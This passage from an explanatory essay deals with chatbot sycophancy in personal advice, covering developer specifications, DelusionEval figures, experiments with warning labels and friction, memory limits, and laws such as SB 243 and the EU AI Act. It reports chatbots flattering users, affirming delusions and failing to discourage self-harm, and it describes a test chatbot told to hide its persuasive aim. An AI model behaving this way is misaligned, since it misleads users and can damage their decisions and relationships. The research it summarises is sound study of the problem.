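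The preference is an obstacle for a company that depends on people coming back, but it is weaker evidence of what is good for users, because the same participants felt they learned more from being challenged. People also enjoy some conversations for reasons unrelated to advice, so a developer might reasonably let a chatbot be agreeable about someone's holiday photographs and more careful when the same person asks whether to leave a marriage.

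### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. The Decoder reported that early in 2025 the company already wanted them to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Even so, OpenAI later released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattery.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes support for human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is close to what Vallor wants from technology, although she would ask whether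 a chatbot strengthens those abilities or merely leaves people free to use them.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so risks "paternalism or worse". It wants the model to consider how users might respond to information they lack or a chance to think again. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision.

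Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should avoid sycophancy and encouraging reliance that does not serve the person. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but does not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

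Both companies thus appeal to what users would think on reflection. This works well for the angry email, because most people can imagine regretting it, but less well for a one-sided verdict. If the woman reflects on her quarrel using only the facts in the chatbot's reply, she will probably endorse her decision to wait for the call. Reflection helps her only if she considers something new, such as her brother's reason for being late.

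### What newer models do

These documents state intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

Some measurements from before the revision show how far models had already changed. *DelusionEval*, which continues conversations taken from the transcripts of people with delusions, gives the percentage of replies that show each kind of behaviour:

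| Source of the replies | Affirms the user | Calls the user or their ideas hugely significant | Dismisses counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 97.9 | 81.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 54.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
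| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 still affirmed users in most of its replies, but it inflated the importance of their ideas far less often than GPT-4o did. Developers can therefore remove much of the most dangerous endorsement without making a model cold. Models have not improved steadily, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20 was more like GPT-4o than GPT-5.4.

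The figures do not show which change in training or instructions caused the improvement. They also concern delusions, where a reply that calls someone's theory world-changing is plainly wrong. A model could stop giving such replies and still tell the woman that her brother was disrespectful.

### Who decides when to push back?

A developer that trains a model to challenge users must decide when a challenge is appropriate, and critics can object that this imposes the developer's values on people who asked for help with their own lives. Suppose a woman has put up with her brother's insults for 20 years and decides to stop seeing him. A chatbot reply that prompts her to consider his feelings favours reconciliation, which some families value far more than others.

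OpenAI says the model should help people think and leave the decision to them. That helps, but the model can still influence a decision by choosing which considerations to raise. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. Few people would dispute the angry email example. The case of the woman who wants to break off contact is harder, because a warning about regret could be wise or could add to the pressure on her to put up with the relationship.

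Publishing the rules lets outsiders dispute them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework and says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Users can also override some defaults, so someone who wants only sympathy can ask for it. But a user who can turn off every objection can also restore the sycophancy, and the people most convinced they are right have the strongest reason to do so.

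Leaving the model unchanged would still involve a value judgement, because training on immediate approval already favours the user over people outside the conversation. The objection that changing the model imposes values on users is strongest against a chatbot that judges family loyalty or keeps arguing after the user has decided. It is much weaker against one that asks a user why her brother was late, because the answer matters whether she puts family loyalty or her own peace first.

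## Changing the product and the law

Companies can also change the product without changing the model, for example by adding a label, a pause or a limit on memory. Lawmakers have mostly chosen such measures, probably because it is easier to check whether a notice appears on a screen than whether a reply is fair to someone outside the conversation. But in experiments, the notices that are easiest to require have done little to change how people use advice.

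### Labels that identify an AI

A label could stop people from mistaking a program for a person and make them more careful about what they read. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the second effect with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

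Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the one-point gap between the AI and human labels could be due to chance. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, used policies on which few people have firm opinions, and readers could not talk to the author. Still, the result matches what Cheng and colleagues found when they labelled advice on quarrels.

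Other research is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. People can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues compared people's opinions before and after reading.

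Labels still help people who would stop typing if they knew they were confiding in a machine, and people who wrongly believe a counsellor is answering. But most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the group that saw no label remembered seeing one.

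### Disclosing what the chatbot does

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a more informative notice. Their chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and was instructed to hide its aim. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

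This is good evidence that people can resist influence once they know its purpose. It is harder to apply to the woman from the birthday dinner, because her chatbot has no secret instruction to turn her against her brother. An honest notice could only describe a tendency, such as agreeing with users.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested notices of this kind in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Some participants saw no banner above the chat. Others saw one that identified the chatbot as an AI, one that added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

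The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and their wish to use it again, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The warnings may have been too weak to test the idea fully. They lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, which means there is only about a 53% chance that a random person who saw a warning would rate the chatbot less objective than a random person who didn't. The warnings may also have had a small benefit. The data are compatible with them reducing participants' sense of being right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the team had decided in advance would matter.

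One explanation the researchers offer is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The woman could read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still think that her brother really was disrespectful. She also can't tell from the banner whether this particular verdict is flattery.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also add friction, a small obstacle that slows people down. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

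Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table covers only the meals for which the AI was wrong.

| Design | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | does not apply |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
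| One of the three obstacles | 27% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and participants would still have done better without the AI on meals where it was wrong. Across all meals, people found the ingredient about equally often with and without an obstacle. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

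People generally gave lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, and the protection was uneven. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking and those who enjoy it less both got better at finding the ingredient. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

#### Letting the model see the user's answer

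Deciding first is risky with a language model in a way it was not in this experiment, because the simulated AI made the same suggestion whatever the participant had chosen. If the woman types "I think I was right" before asking for advice, she gives the chatbot another opinion to agree with.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) suggests that users' mistakes can carry over into a model's advice. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o. For each additional item that a participant wrongly put in the top group, the model's recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items. Some items may mislead both people and models, which would explain part of the link. Even so, designers who ask for the user's view first would do well to withhold it from the model until the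 model has answered.

#### Later tests

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people did short writing tasks with six kinds of friction. In one design, users drafted their own answer before the chatbot replied. In another, the chatbot only asked questions, much like the Socratic assistant that philosophers have proposed. All six designs made participants feel that the text was more their own, but also took more time and work. Participants sometimes spent that effort managing the interface instead of thinking about the task.

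The type of question also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a study of 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A design called "Assumptions" reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, although participants found another design, "WhatIf", more helpful. In the birthday quarrel, the woman might similarly be told that the advice assumes her brother had no good reason to be late, and asked whether she knows this.

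Warnings may work better when they appear at the moment of manipulation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to flattery, hidden advertising and similar tactics. They tested it on 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program and 53.7% when it warned them as the manipulation happened.

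When participants also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance. The groups, of about 30 people each, were too small to rank the designs reliably. Warnings might also put people off good recommendations, which these figures don't measure.

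Participants found sycophancy especially hard to notice. They flagged only 4% of sycophantic turns and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them, the highest rate for any tactic. A program that warns users when a chatbot is being sycophantic about a private quarrel would also have to judge whether the chatbot's agreement is justified, and it would have only the same one-sided story to go on.

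### Break reminders and referrals

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, and some laws now require reminders every three hours. These measures may help people who talk to a chatbot all evening, but they will rarely reach someone who wants advice about a quarrel, since that person could have an answer within five minutes.

Reminders that the chatbot is not human could also do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, so a reminder might encourage them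 to confide more. It might also make an isolated person feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on attachment but did not test reminders. They call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

A rule requiring referral to a crisis service has a clearer purpose. It addresses a failure that Moore and colleagues found in chat logs, where chatbots often neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed users to help. But showing someone a telephone number does not ensure that they call it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to help before his death.

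For everyday advice, the most useful referral is often to someone who knows the people involved. A chatbot could suggest that the woman ask her brother, or a guest who saw the argument. It should probably do so before giving a verdict, because its agreement can leave people feeling they have discussed the matter enough.

### Limits on memory and personalisation

Personal information can make advice more useful, and the British trial found that it can also make people slightly more likely to follow it. The simplest way to limit its use is to let users switch memory off. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) recommends disabling chat history where possible, mainly for privacy, and acknowledges that this can make replies less personal. The paper did not test whether disabling chat history reduces over-reliance.

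A finer limit would control how a chatbot uses what it remembers. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study about companion chatbots, distinguishes keeping information from having permission to use it. Interviewees wanted chatbots to respect corrections and leave closed topics alone. If the woman tells her chatbot in March that her brother is selfish, it might keep the remark but should not bring it up in June as a fact about him.

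Deleting all of a chatbot's memories would also remove some protection. If a user quarrels with her brother, a chatbot that remembers the quarrel could also remember that she later learned he had been sitting with a sick friend. Developers could therefore store such facts separately from the user's opinions of other people, and let her inspect both. This would not stop the chatbot from agreeing with whatever she types in the current conversation.

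### Teaching users about sycophancy

Koyuturk and colleagues designed their survival study to test a short course. All participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general techniques for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave out their assumptions and ask for criticism and evidence.

After participants received the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat their wrong items at exactly the same rank. But it carried over as many wrong items overall, and the trained group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. The trained group had also started with more mirroring, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the study tests the additional training, not the basic warning.

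*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience an AI's failures as well as read about them. It draws on inoculation research, which exposes people to a weak form of manipulation so they can resist a stronger one later. In one field experiment, 90-second videos shown as YouTube advertisements improved viewers' ability to identify manipulative content. But participants in the *AI Watchdog* study who were briefed in advance still followed bad recommendations, so recognising a tactic may not be enough to resist it.

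A lesson on asking chatbots for personal advice could have users describe an old quarrel of their own twice, once from each side, and compare the chatbot's verdicts. Users who see it clear both parties learn that its agreement can depend on who is telling the story. Researchers could test a month later whether users remember this when they are angry.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear most directly on empathic chatbots. The table gives their position in December 2026.

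| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Identify the chatbot as an AI if a reasonable person would be misled; keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | Operators of AI companions | Tell all users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | 5 November 2025 |
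| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists | Leave therapy to licensed professionals, who may not let AI conduct it or make independent treatment decisions | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
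| EU AI Act, article 5 | Anyone who sells or uses an AI system in the EU | Avoid manipulation, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |

#### Companion laws and general chatbots

Neither state law names ChatGPT or any other product, so whether a product is covered depends on each law's definitions. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts some video-game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

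A general chatbot that remembers its users and comforts them seems to fit this definition, even if its maker designed it for another purpose. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction.

New York's definition is narrower. *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. It must remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could argue that its general assistant is exempt, although a user who has confided in it for months might disagree.

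The definition may also exclude the woman's chatbot if she switches memory off, since it would no longer have the first feature, even if it gives her the same verdict.

The states also impose different duties. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires notices for users of every age, while California requires break reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. California requires operators to publish their crisis protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

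None of these duties requires advice to be fair. An operator could display every notice on time, refer every user in crisis, and still run a chatbot that takes the woman's side whatever she did. The laws were written mainly for other purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes most of that year's US proposals as focusing on transparency, safety protocols and young people.

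California has since added further rules for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). These rules do not help adults who ask a chatbot for advice, for example about a family dinner.

#### Therapy and manipulation

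Illinois regulates therapy rather than a type of chatbot. A company may not offer therapy through an AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The state defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Advice about a quarrel would not normally count, and the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company can therefore avoid the law's restrictions largely by being careful how it describes its product, even if users bring it problems they would take to a therapist.

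The European rules have the widest reach because they apply to general chatbots as well as companions. Article 50(1) requires the kind of notice that made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest also requiring companies to disclose a system's persuasive intent, modelled on the EU's rules for political advertising. Because this disclosure depends on what the company reports, they want it to be binding and open to audit.

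Article 5 is more relevant to over-reliance because it concerns influence on people's decisions. It bans techniques that work below people's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, if they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation.

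A chatbot that deliberately isolated a lonely user from her family might well break these rules. They are harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy, which can arise because raters preferred agreeable replies, without anyone intending to manipulate users. A few weeks of silence between a brother and sister would also probably not count as significant harm. The total harm across millions of users may be considerable even if no single case meets the threshold.

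### Testing models before release

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to recognise sycophancy as a separate kind of harm. They propose behavioural audits that would require developers, before releasing a new model, to measure how often it affirms users and how far it reinforces users' harmful views of themselves. They doubt that the market will solve the problem, because users prefer agreeable models.

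The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports the proposal, since a required measurement might have revealed its sycophancy before release. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days without such a law, and its newer GPT-5.4 flatters deluded users much less. Companies evidently have some reason to act, at least when the flattery is obvious enough to embarrass them.

Cost is the easiest objection to assess. Cheng and colleagues used 11,587 prompts in their tests, which is very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Experiments with human participants cost much more, and developers release new versions often. A small firm or a volunteer project that adapts an open model might struggle to afford even the prompt-based tests. Regulators could require testing only for widely used products, and human trials only after a major change.

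An audit could also threaten free expression. If a government sets a maximum rate of agreement, it influences what chatbots may tell people about their marriages, families and beliefs, and users have an interest in hearing sympathetic answers as well as critical ones. Requiring a company to publish its results is less intrusive because it does not dictate the replies. But the government would still be endorsing one definition of sycophancy, and a company with a poor score would feel pressure to change its replies.

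The hardest question is therefore who decides when an AI system's agreement is excessive. A regulator that adopted the Reddit verdicts used by Cheng and colleagues would enforce one community's view of, for example, what siblings owe each other. A maximum rate of such agreement would also reward developers who overcorrect by making their systems disagree too often.

Auditors could avoid much of this by testing consistency, as Naveed and Fain did with conflicts told from both sides. An auditor can count how often a model clears both narrators without deciding who was right. The audit would also need to count how often the model blames both, since a model that blamed everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. Neither rate should be zero, because sometimes both people behaved well or both behaved badly, but a large difference between two models on the same conflicts would be informative.

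Developers could train their models to pass a published test, so auditors would have to keep some of the conflicts secret. Auditors would also have to repeat the test after release, because a chatbot's behavior can change. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions overnight during the GPT-4o episode, and a chatbot's memory of a user builds up only once she starts confiding in it.
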